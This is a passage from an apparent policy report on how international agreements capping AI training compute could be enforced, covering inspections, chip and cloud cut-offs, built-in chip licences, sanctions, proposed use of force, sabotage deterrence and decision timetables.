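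The amount of compute that matters keeps changing too. The IAEA has used the same significant quantities for decades because the physics of a bomb is fixed, but researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take about 1.25 × 10^24 in two years, and could be trained in ten months on 125 H100s instead of 1,000. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, and progress may be faster or slower for the abilities that worry governments. Daley points out that models can also become more capable without a new training run, by using more compute when they answer a question.

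Inspectors could prove that every run stayed below a cap even as the models became more dangerous. Governments would have to lower the cap to keep covering models with the same abilities, and smaller facilities could then break it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the cap falls. A chip registry would remain useful for longer because it does not depend on a building's size, but it can account only for chips that inspectors recorded before somebody hid them.

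## Penalties that could be attached to compute commitments

Inspectors can report missing chips or an unexplained training record, but they cannot penalize those responsible. Researchers have proposed responses that range from a request for an explanation to an air strike. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed the most complete set in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which includes a draft treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligence (AI far smarter than humans at every mental task) to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with today's methods. Their treaty would create a coalition led by the United States and China and forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. They accept that the political will for this does not exist yet.

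### Questions, closer checks and pauses

Baker and colleagues list what inspectors could do when the evidence is suspicious but inconclusive. The mildest step is to ask for clarification, ideally through a standing commission of experts. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1972 for their missile treaties. When Soviet officials complained that shelters over American missile silos blocked the view from satellites, the Americans made the shelters smaller. Talks were much less effective in the case of a radar at Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty on missile defence. The United States raised it in 1983, but the Soviet government admitted the violation only in 1989.

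Inspectors could also check more of the suspicious site's records, which would make false records easier to catch. The extra checks would take time and money, which gives an honest operator a reason to keep its records in order. If doubts remained, human inspectors could examine material that only automated programs had previously seen, and eventually read the developer's code. This would expose an innocent country's secrets, and a rival might raise doubts just to see them.

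In an emergency, inspectors could demand that a country turn off some or all of its clusters while they investigate. This would stop any violation on those chips, though not on hidden ones. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 idle H100s would cost $4.8 million a day, or $144 million over 30 days, and customers who rely on them would lose more. A treaty would have to specify who pays if the suspicion proves wrong. The draft by Scher and colleagues would make shutdowns routine by requiring monitored chips to stay off whenever inspectors cannot verify how they are being used, which gives the operator a strong reason to help the inspectors.

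Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties, to stop a country from breaking the rules in many small, deniable steps. If the full penalty is $1 billion and the evidence in one incident suggests a 30 percent chance of a breach, the other members could charge $300 million. Ten such incidents would cost $3 billion, as much as three proven breaches. But an honest country with faulty meters would pay too, and the members would have to agree on the probability of a breach in each incident.

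### Cutting off chips, machines and cloud services

A heavier penalty would stop the violator from acquiring more computing power. Under the draft treaty, members could normally sell each other AI chips as long as the treaty's technical body tracked the chips. Sales of chip-making machines would need the consent of every member of the governing council, because a chip is useful for only a few years but a factory can make chips for much longer. Members would not normally sell chips or chip-making machines to countries outside the treaty, and they could also stop those countries from renting chips or using AI models over the internet. If the council found that a member had broken the rules, it could order that member to give up AI hardware.

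*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the cut-off to memory, chip design software and the updates that keep chips running properly. Companies that hid production or sales could face fines or lose the right to export.

These threats look strong because very few companies make the essential parts. Scher and colleagues estimate that TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and think that only two or three of its factories can make most AI chips. TSMC also dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Three firms make that memory, and ASML services the lithography machines that only it can make. Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States could therefore cause most of the harm without a Security Council vote. Refusing to sell is usually lawful retorsion, although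 WTO rules restrict export bans and the supplying countries would probably have to invoke the national security exception.

In June 2026 the United States showed how fast a supplier can act. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreigner. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards the day before. Anthropic concluded that it had to turn off the models for everyone, including Americans, to comply. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 30 June.

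The order stopped access within a day, but it affected millions of users who had done nothing wrong. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Cato Institute's *We’re Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, expects the government to use export controls again on a company that does not "cooperate". No published rule defines cooperation. Companies and countries have less reason to avoid any particular conduct if they cannot tell which conduct will bring a penalty.

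### Why a chip cut-off may fail

A country cut off from new chips can still use the ones it has. Epoch AI attributed 1.12 million advanced chips to China, though it did not know who owned them. A million H100s could reach 10^27 FLOP, the highest of the proposed caps, in about a month. Many of China's chips are weaker than an H100, but a country with that many could break any of the caps without another delivery.

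Cutting off a country's chip supply does more harm over several years. If the largest training runs keep growing four- to fivefold a year, a country that can't add chips will soon fall far behind. A cut-off is therefore a serious threat to a government that wants to keep up for many years, but a weak one to a government that needs only a single forbidden run.

China is also building its own supply of chips and the machines that make them. Huawei designs AI chips, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes them with older lithography machines. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team had built a prototype of the kind of machine that only ASML sells. The prototype had not yet produced a working chip, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for one. If they are right, the threat to withhold ASML's machines could become much weaker within a few years, and using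 it would give China more reason to develop its own machines quickly.

Cutting off chip supplies also costs the suppliers money. When the United States restricted Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, in April 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge. By that December, President Trump had agreed to let Nvidia sell a stronger chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. Companies would lobby in the same way against a cut-off ordered by a treaty body, and some governments would listen.

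The violator might also be one of the countries that control the supply of chips. American companies design most AI chips and carry out many of the largest training runs. If the United States broke a compute treaty, Taiwan would have to stop sending chips to the country it relies on for protection against China. China also has leverage, since it refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, which are needed for chip-making machines, cars and weapons. It announced broad limits on exporting them in October 2025, and suspended the newest limits a month later as part of a trade truce. A treaty between the United States and China could use the threat of cutting off chips or rare earths as a penalty, but each country would then be threatening the other's whole economy over a single training run.

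Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI and other global risks, argues in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* for restoring and strengthening chip export controls now. He thinks majorities in both American parties would support this, and that it would improve the American position in any treaty talks with China. That could work, but only if the United States were willing to relax the controls in exchange for a verified promise.

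### Import bans on uncertified countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies for meeting agreed standards of AI oversight. Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains contained AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to sell it chips and other inputs. The import ban would put pressure even on a country that makes its own chips, because it still needs foreign customers. For example, if carmakers in an uncertified country designed their cars with a locally trained model, they would lose their buyers in every certified country.

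The plan borrows from aviation safety and the money-laundering lists, and it resembles the Montreal Protocol's limits on products that contained CFCs. Customs officers can test a refrigerator for CFCs, but they can't test a car to find out which AI model helped design it. As more companies use AI, a strict ban would come to cover nearly everything the country sells. A ban on only AI services and products that run an AI model would be easier to enforce but hurt the country less.

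Governments are also less likely to use a penalty this large. The United States bought about $439 billion of goods from China in 2024. A ban on even half of those imports would be a very large loss for China, but American shops and factories would also have to replace the goods or go without. Smaller countries would be easier to penalize, so a certifying body would face the complaint already made about FATF, that it punishes weak countries but not powerful ones.

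A ban could also break WTO rules. Supporters would defend it on national security grounds, as the United States defended its steel tariffs. A WTO panel rejected that defence in December 2022, and the United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the case. Rasser suggests a smaller version, in which a new American agency would review the security of advanced models and allied governments would recognise each other's reviews.

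### Licences and limits built into the chip

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose building some penalties into the hardware, so that customs officers would not be needed to enforce them. They call the whole system a "Compute Pause Button". One co-author, Joep Meindertsma, works for the campaign group PauseAI.

Each chip could have a licence for a set number of operations. After performing that many, the chip would slow down or stop until its owner obtained another licence. The owner could load the licence from a memory stick, so the method would work even in a data centre with no internet connection. A treaty body would punish a violator by refusing to renew its licences.

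The length of a licence determines how much computing a violator can do before it expires. With new one-month licences, the owner of 10,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP, so a treaty that capped runs at that size would need much shorter licences. One-week licences would allow about 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. Shorter licences give the treaty body more control, but a late renewal would stop honest customers' work sooner.

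A compute cap could be built into the chips themselves. In one design that Al Ramiah and colleagues describe, a small secure processor beside each AI chip counts its operations and attaches a receipt to every result, so the next chip has a record of how much computing went into the data it receives. The hardware can add up the receipts to calculate the total computing used for a model and stop the run before it crosses the cap. A related idea, model locking, would encrypt a trained model so that nobody could release it without a key from an outside body, but it would not stop the company that trained the model from misusing it internally.

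Chip licences that rely on a software update could be ready within a year, according to Al Ramiah and colleagues, but they would be easy to tamper with, and a skilled violator might forge new licences. The secure processor would be much harder to defeat, but it needs several more years of research. A developer might also split a large run into pieces that each stay below the cap. Neither method affects older chips unless someone modifies them, and the owner of an unmodified chip can decline the update.

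Slowing the connections between groups of chips, as Scher and Thiergart suggested, may not work for long either. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite recent work at Google DeepMind that cut the data flow needed for a large joint training run by a factor of about 100. If that holds for the largest models, slow connections will offer much less protection than earlier proposals assumed.

### Who would hold the switch

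Remote controls on AI chips caused a dispute before anyone had agreed to install them. In May 2025, American lawmakers introduced a bill that would require exported AI chips to report their location. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chip contained tracking or remote shutdown features. Nvidia said its chips had no kill switches or secret access, and argued that adding them would help hackers and hostile governments. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, weeks after the United States had allowed Nvidia to sell it again.

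A suspicious government may therefore prefer weaker chips of its own to better ones that a rival could turn off, and buyers in other countries might do the same. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, but it is right about the security risk, because anyone who stole the shutdown key could disable thousands of data centres at once.

However, China objected to a switch that the United States might control in secret, which is different from a system that both countries design and inspect. Scher and colleagues mention several options but leave them out of their main draft. The United States and China could install kill switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters. Chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep running. Or the two countries could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize them if their owner left the treaty.

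Mutual kill switches could make a crisis more dangerous. If each side could wipe out the other's AI capacity in seconds, a government that expected a war would have a reason to use its switch first. Expiring licences are less abrupt, because the chips stop one by one and start again if the countries settle the dispute. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any penalty that works through monitoring equipment. This would protect an innocent country from one hostile rival, but a violator whose approval is needed could block its own punishment.

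### When the expected gain is very large

If the council found a violation, the draft treaty would let it call for sanctions. Under the draft, members should normally try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council before using force. Scher and colleagues based this part on the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members used similar powers against Syria.

How well such measures would deter a country depends on what its leaders expect to gain. If a country produces $20 trillion a year and its leaders think a forbidden model would add 1 percent to output in each of the next five years, they expect to gain $1 trillion. A penalty of $300 billion, roughly the value of the Russian central bank reserves that Western governments froze in 2022, would offset less than a third of that gain. The freeze was one of the largest financial penalties in history, and Russia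 continued fighting in Ukraine after it.

The table uses the earlier condition for deterrence, d × r × L > G, but also covers cases where the response comes early enough to stop the run, so the violator loses the gain as well as incurring the penalty.

| Chance of detection and response (d × r) | Does a response stop the run in time? | Expected gain | Expected penalty | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
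| 40% | No | $1,000 billion | $120 billion | No |
| 100% | No | $1,000 billion | $300 billion | No |
| 40% | Yes | $600 billion | $120 billion | No |
| 80% | Yes | $200 billion | $240 billion | Yes, narrowly |

If the chance of detection and response is 40 percent and the run is not interrupted, the penalty would have to exceed $2.5 trillion. No sanctions have come close to that, and fines on companies look even smaller. At the same odds, the €600 million fine in the earlier AI Act example would deter only breaches worth less than €240 million.

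A finished model can be copied in minutes. This is a strong reason to prefer measures that interrupt a training run, such as a pause or a refused licence, over penalties imposed afterwards. It is also a reason to look for violations while the chips are still running.

The numbers are invented, and the expected gain depends on what leaders believe. If they thought the forbidden model had only a one in ten chance of working, their expected gain would be $100 billion, and a 40 percent risk of the $300 billion penalty would deter them. If they shared the institute's view that superintelligence would kill them too, they would expect to gain nothing and would hardly need deterring. Scher and colleagues hope that world leaders will adopt this view, and want severe penalties available for those who do not.

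Sanctions could also apply to individuals. The draft would require each member to punish researchers who do forbidden work and to offer asylum to foreign whistleblowers and their families. A government running a secret project would not prosecute its own staff, but it would have to worry that some of them might leave and accept asylum.

### The case for and against force

If other measures fail, or there is no time to try them, Article XII of the draft allows any member to take "Protective Actions" against a country that is trying to build superintelligence. These could include cyberattacks, seizing chips and bombing data centres. The article covers countries outside the treaty, including those that have left it. A departing member would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters during a one-year notice period. It would therefore lose far more by leaving than Canada did when it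 left the Kyoto Protocol.

The draft sets conditions meant to limit abuse. The attacker must have credible evidence, act proportionately, and publicly name its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It may not seize territory or overthrow a government. Other members agree not to retaliate, and the council reviews each attack afterwards. Scher and colleagues argue that powerful countries would act anyway if they felt threatened enough, so stating the rules openly makes the threat clearer and misuse easier to identify. The Chemical Weapons Convention, their model for the milder penalties, has no provision for such attacks.

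The legal basis for using force to stop a training run is weak. The UN Charter forbids force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval, and Article 51 allows self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may also stop an attack that is about to happen, but a training run is not an attack, and it may take months. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor that it said would produce nuclear weapons, and the Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike. The Charter also overrides other treaties, so states could not make unlawful force lawful by agreeing to tolerate it.

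The historical cases that Scher and colleagues cite are not encouraging either. Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly built, destroyed many of Iran's centrifuges around 2010, but Iran had far more of them by 2013. In December 1998 American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for obstructing weapons inspectors, who then stayed out of the country for almost four years. After the strikes on Iran in June 2025, inspectors lost track of its most dangerous uranium. In both countries, bombing damaged known facilities but left other governments knowing less about what remained.

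An attack on a data centre would destroy chips that might take years to replace, but the researchers would still know their methods, and copies of the model could survive elsewhere. If the target were in the United States or China, the attack could also start a war between nuclear powers. A treaty promise not to treat a missile strike as provocative would do little to prevent that.

### Deterrence by sabotage

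In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace without a treaty. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one country seemed close to a superintelligence that could dominate the rest, its rivals would sabotage the project, covertly at first, then with open cyberattacks, and as a last resort with missiles. Because every country would expect this, none would try to build such a system.

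They deny calling for attacks. They compare their work to Cold War studies of mutual assured destruction, which described how nuclear powers deterred each other without recommending nuclear war. They say countries already have the means and motive to sabotage dangerous projects, so it is better to make the resulting standoff stable.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence has weaknesses. A nuclear power threatens to respond to an attack that everyone can see, whereas under MAIM a government would have to act before the danger arrived, on disputed evidence about activity inside a data centre. It could strike too early, at an ordinary commercial project, or too late, when the model was finished. Rivals would also have to know roughly what would provoke a strike, but there is no agreed test for when a project has become a bid for superintelligence.

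*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises a different problem with MAIM. If developers make their projects very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, a missile strike would be the only remaining threat, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. MAIM would therefore work best while data centres were poorly defended. Poor defences are undesirable because they also expose models to theft, which already gives developers good reason to strengthen them.

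The threat of sabotage may still deter some projects, since a government about to spend $100 billion on a data centre has to consider whether a rival could ruin it. But MAIM includes no inspectors who could clear a suspected country, no agreed way to ask for an explanation and no set point at which the attacks stop.

### Rewards for keeping the commitment

Penalties work better when membership is worth keeping. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the researcher Haydn Belfield's proposal for a "Secure Chips Agreement", which he describes as a Non-Proliferation Treaty for the most advanced AI chips. The nuclear treaty offered help with peaceful nuclear energy to countries that gave up nuclear weapons. In *Chips for Peace* (2024), the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe proposed a similar bargain for AI. Members would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of safe AI widely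 and keep non-members from undercutting them.

The draft treaty offers members security, access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and the right to make and own AI chips without fear of attack. Governments could also buy chips from private owners, or offer cheap electricity to owners who move their chips into monitored buildings.

A useful package need not be very expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, a year's use of 10,000 H100s costs about $175 million. Coalition members could provide that much computing time to each of 20 countries for $3.5 billion a year, a small sum next to what the largest technology companies spend on data centres. The package would do little to attract the United States or China, which already have far more computing power and would join mainly so that the other would show restraint.

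The kind of reward also matters. In the 1950s Canada gave India a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use both peacefully. India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974, and neither supplier could take back what it had delivered. A gift of chips carries the same risk. Access to chips in someone else's data centre is safer for the giver, which can see how much computing the recipient uses and cut it off at once if it commits a violation.

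A country that built its hospitals, banks and schools on such a service would have a lot to lose by breaking its promise. But its government would remember June 2026, when Anthropic's foreign customers lost access to two models overnight because of a dispute they had no part in. Many governments would want a guarantee that the supplier could cut them off only after a finding against them, or would ask for their own chips instead.

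## Who decides, and how quickly

A country that depends on foreign chips will want a formal finding against it to be required before anyone can cut off its supply. Findings take time, and a training run may be over within weeks or even days. A treaty can stop a forbidden run only if the people with authority to act agree before it ends, or if the chips stay off until they decide.

| Decision rule | Who can block a decision | If nobody acts | How long real cases took |
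|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Board: majority of those voting | No single state, though twelve absent members could deny the Board a quorum | No finding and no referral | From discovery to finding, about three weeks (Iraq) to about six years (Iran's second case) |
| Security Council: nine votes and no veto | Any permanent member, or any seven members that withhold their votes | No sanctions | Five days after North Korea's first nuclear test; 52 months after the exposure of Iran's secret sites |
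| WTO: reverse consensus | Nobody on paper; since 2019, a losing government that appeals | The ruling or the retaliation goes through | About three years on paper; seven for the meat-label case |
| Chemical Weapons Convention: two-thirds | Fourteen of the 41 council members, or just over a third of those voting in the conference | The accused keeps its rights | A year from the report on Syria's air force to the loss of Syria's vote |
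| Snapback, for Iran only | No single state | Sanctions return 30 days after a complaint | 30 days |
| Draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues: consensus of the United States and China | Either of the two | No inspection, finding or penalty | Never used; it allows 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint, 5 days to explain, and 24 hours to admit inspectors once the council approves |

Under four of these rules, an accused government is safe if the others do nothing, but under reverse consensus and snapback it needs a vote in its favor. What happens when nobody acts often matters more than the size of the majority required.

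Governments cause much of the delay. According to Reuters, the IAEA sent its report on Iran to member states on 31 May 2025, and the Board made its finding twelve days later. The Board then waited nearly 15 months to refer the case, but did so within eight days of the inspectors' latest report, which the Arms Control Association dates to 1 September 2026. A treaty could set a deadline for voting, but a government that doesn't want a finding could still vote no.

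### A secret run on 10,000 chips

The length of a training run in days is

C ÷ (n × s × u × 86,400)

where *C* is the total FLOP, *n* the number of chips, *s* the operations each chip can do per second, and *u* the share of that speed it achieves. For an H100 at about 10^15 operations a second and 40 percent of full speed, the results are:

| Size of run | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
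| 10^24 FLOP | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 290 days | 29 days |

These assumptions are illustrative, and a real developer might be faster. In one calculation, Scher and colleagues assume that chips run at 50 percent of full speed and use a less precise number format, which doubles the operations each chip can do per second. On those assumptions, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in under 12 days.

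Suppose a company secretly starts a run of 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 chips, and an employee reports it within the hour. Most real alarms would come later, so this example favors the inspectors. The next table shows how the case would proceed under four timetables. The "fastest nuclear record" combines the three weeks the IAEA's Board took in the Iraq case in 1991 with the five days the Security Council took in the North Korea case in 2006. The draft AI treaty sets no time limit for two of the steps, so their figures are guesses: two days for the council to approve an inspection, and two weeks for it to reach a finding and choose a penalty.

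| Step | Draft AI treaty | Fastest nuclear record | Iran from 2002 | WTO timetable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation due, or talks end | Day 5 | No deadline | No deadline | Day 60 |
| Inspectors on site | Day 8 | Already there | Month 6 | No inspectors |
| Finding | Day 22 | Day 21 | Month 37 | Month 14 |
| First penalty | Day 22 | Day 26 | Month 52 | Month 37 |
| The 29-day run by then | About three-quarters done | Nine-tenths done | Over for 51 months | Over for 36 months |

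The draft's timetable is fast enough to interrupt this run, but not before the run exceeds the treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP. It would pass the cap on day 3, two days before the explanation was due, and reach 2.8 times the cap by the time inspectors arrived. Members could instead skip the request for an explanation and ask for an inspection immediately. If both powers agreed the same day, inspectors could be inside when the run had used about a third of the compute the cap allows. With 100,000 chips, the whole run would end on day 3, before any of the four timetables would lead to a penalty.

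A cooperative government could act much faster, because the draft requires members to halt any forbidden run they discover. The timetable matters most when the government is running or protecting the project.

The WTO's trade rules would be too slow for a training run that ends before a panel reports. Even in urgent cases, such as those about perishable food, a panel aims to report within three months. Countries cannot retaliate over a breach that has already ended, so the violator would face no penalty unless the treaty also banned keeping or using the model.

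If enforcement moved at the speed of Iran's first case, the company could complete about 55 such runs, one after another, before the first UN sanctions. It could complete 15 in the time between Iran's 2025 finding and its 2026 referral. The comparison is a little unfair to the nuclear system, since Iran needed years to build and run its centrifuges, and late sanctions could still pressure it to stop. Once a model was finished, sanctions would have much less left to stop.

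The formula also gives the largest number of hidden chips for which a slow procedure would still work. If a treaty body needs 15 days from the start of a run to stop it, it can keep the run from reaching 10^25 FLOP on up to about 19,000 chips, but from reaching 10^24 on only about 1,900. This is a good argument for the draft's ban on unmonitored clusters of more than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which gives even a slow council time to decide.

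### Approval before the run starts

If a training run needs permission, a slow decision holds up the developer rather than the inspectors. The draft requires permission for runs above 10^22 FLOP, a total that 10,000 H100s would reach in about 42 minutes. The developer must hand over its training code, its data and an estimate of the FLOP the run will use. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must then both approve the run in writing, and either side can refuse or demand changes.

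Requiring approval before a training run starts reduces the problem of false accusations, because starting without approval is a breach and nobody has to prove that the model is dangerous. However, honest developers have to wait and show their code to a foreign government.

A Chinese inspector could also hold up an American company's model for commercial reasons, or the reverse, and the draft sets no deadline and requires no explanation. It allows exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars, but either country can veto those too. It would be fairer to give inspectors perhaps ten days to object on listed grounds, and to let a neutral expert settle disputes. Automatic approval after ten days would be riskier, because a developer could get it by sending inspectors more data than they could review in that time.

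Requiring approval does not stop a great power from starting an unapproved run on hidden chips, but it makes the breach easier to prove if someone finds the chips.

### Stopping the chips on suspicion

Courts often order one side to stop what it is doing until they decide the case. The International Court of Justice can do this fairly quickly. On 16 March 2022, 18 days after Ukraine brought its case, the court ordered Russia to suspend its military operations in Ukraine, but Russia ignored the order.

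A treaty body could similarly freeze a suspected run for 14 days while inspectors check the records. Developers regularly save copies of a model during training, so an innocent run could resume where it left off, and its operator would lose time and money but not the work. At the rental price used earlier, $2 per chip-hour, 10,000 idle chips would cost about $6.7 million over the two weeks. If only one frozen run in 20 is forbidden, innocent operators would lose about $128 million for every forbidden run stopped. A common fund could repay them, or the accusing state could if it knew the accusation was false.

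WTO rules, by contrast, forbid retaliation while arbitrators are still working out the amount, so the injured side bears the losses from the delay. This is sensible for cattle exports, where money can in principle make up for the loss, but less so when the other side may finish something irreversible in the meantime.

Countries would be tempted to use freezes against their rivals. The draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If all 20 targeted the same data centre and each brought a 14-day freeze, the centre would be idle for 280 days. A limit for each site would prevent this, as would requiring new evidence for a second freeze.

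The draft itself grants only narrow emergency powers. Its technical body can pause a monitored training run that shows worrying abilities. The body's director-general can immediately tighten the compute thresholds for 30 days if waiting would create a security risk. But the United States and China can each veto the technical body's decisions, so either could cancel a pause on its own project.

A great power might refuse to turn off its chips, but the other members would know within a day or two, and the treaty could count the refusal as a breach. They would not have to wait for an investigation that the suspect could drag out for years.

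### Penalties that apply unless members vote them down

Snapback worked in 30 days because the penalty was ready and nobody had to vote for it. That is still one day longer than the 29-day run, so a version for AI would have to work within days. Members could agree on a list of penalties in advance, starting with one that is easy to reverse, such as a stop on new chip deliveries. This first penalty would take effect three days after a complaint unless most members voted against it.

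Inspections can also go ahead by default. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection proceeds unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes within 12 hours to stop it. Scher and colleagues modelled their inspections on that treaty but reversed the default, so both powers must approve an inspection. This seems a serious weakness, because a country with something to hide may be one of the two and could block the inspection. However, no state had requested a challenge inspection under the Convention by 2025, so its stronger rule had not been tested in practice.

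Automatic penalties are the remedy most likely to punish an innocent country, because an unchecked complaint can trigger them. A hostile government could also use complaints to harass a competitor. Requiring a technical finding before the countdown to penalties starts would reduce both risks but take longer. Another option is to require complaints from two members that are not allies.

Great powers have sometimes accepted rules of this kind. In the WTO, they agreed to reverse consensus for cases against themselves, perhaps because the penalties were limited and each expected to win some cases too. Snapback applied only to Iran, so no permanent member risked sanctions. In both systems, other decisions still needed the great powers' consent, and some later withheld it. The United States blocked the appointment of WTO judges, and Russia and China blocked the panel that would monitor the restored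 sanctions.

An AI treaty would therefore need the same default for its staff and budget. Officials could stay until members chose a successor, and the inspectors' mandate could renew automatically unless members voted to end it. However, this would make it hard to remove a bad official or end a badly designed inspection programme.

### Leaving the facts to inspectors

Members could also let technical staff establish what happened, then decide the response themselves. Inspectors would have a fixed time to publish how many chips they found, whether the records explained the work done on them, and how uncertain the findings were. An accused member could challenge the measurements before a second group of experts, which would protect it against a false accusation better than a vote among its rivals.

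The IAEA Statute gives staff some independence by forbidding them to take instructions from governments. The technical body in the AI draft would be less independent, because either power could veto its decisions. It would be safer to let the two powers choose its head together but give neither any control over what it reports.

Rivals could still mislead the inspectors with false intelligence. A great power could refuse to let the inspectors in, but it could not stop them from reporting the refusal. Publishing a report does not stop a training run, so this remedy has to be combined with one of the others.

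Someone must also decide what the facts mean. The draft treats any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. This saves time by avoiding arguments about motive, but a company that made an accounting error could be accused of endangering humanity.

That accusation could lead to one of the draft's "Protective Actions", such as an air strike, which a member can take without a finding or anyone's permission. The council can condemn the action afterwards only by consensus, so the United States or China could block a ruling against itself. Because the draft requires agreement for an inspection but not for an air strike, a member frustrated by a deadlocked council would have a reason to choose the strike. Scher and colleagues hope their short deadlines will persuade members to wait for a ruling, but the draft sets no deadline for the ruling itself.

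### If the violator is the United States or China

Each of the two powers could block a case against itself, both in the UN Security Council and on the draft treaty's own council.

In a body with only two members, any voting rule lets one side decide a dispute between them. The accused can block any decision that requires consensus, while the accuser always wins if decisions stand unless both members reject them. Someone else has to decide, such as a panel of experts whom both sides approved before any dispute arose. Adding more governments while keeping consensus would make agreement less likely. If each of five members had an independent 90 percent chance of supporting a well-founded case, all five would support it only 59 percent of the time.

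The draft partly reflects this. It requires the United States and China to run their own verification programmes and gives both everything the technical body learns. Each country would judge for itself whether the other was complying. If it decided the other was not, it would most likely stop complying too, which the general law of treaties permits after a serious breach.

The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of breaching the 1987 missile treaty, and left the treaty in 2019. Russia did not return to compliance, and in 2025 it announced it would no longer observe the treaty's limits either.

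Whether the threat of withdrawal deters cheating depends on how much each side values the other's restraint, and for how long. Suppose a government values its rival's restraint at $50 billion a year. With the 5 percent discount used by Downs and colleagues, losing that restraint forever is equivalent to losing $950 billion today. A government that expects the AI race to be over in three years would put the loss at less than $150 billion, so a much smaller gain would tempt it to cheat.

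The threat to withdraw also works better for some commitments than others. The treaty that Daley imagines in War on the Rocks requires countries to declare training runs but does not cap them. If one side hid a run, the other could stop declaring its own, and each would lose roughly as much information as it withheld. If a treaty capped dangerous training, withdrawing in response to a violation would create a second dangerous project. A government that believed any superintelligence would be fatal could not credibly threaten to build one in response.

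Mistakes could also end a treaty. Suppose each of the two sides has a 5 percent chance each year of wrongly concluding that the other has cheated, and the treaty ends the first time this happens. Even if nobody ever cheats, the treaty has only a 36 percent chance of lasting ten years (0.95^20). Temporary responses would make it more likely to last. For example, a country could stop sharing declarations for 90 days, then resume if the other side had admitted inspectors. In Daley's version, the parties would agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it, which would make an overreaction less likely.

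He also says such a bargain makes sense only if both sides expect AI development to continue and neither believes that a small lead would become a lasting monopoly. The harm from rushing to catch up after a surprise must also outweigh the benefit of secrecy. A country that is ahead and expects its lead to be decisive would gain little from the other side's declarations, and would give up some of its advantage by making its own. It would have little reason to sign, and if it had already signed, it would lose little from the other side's withdrawal.
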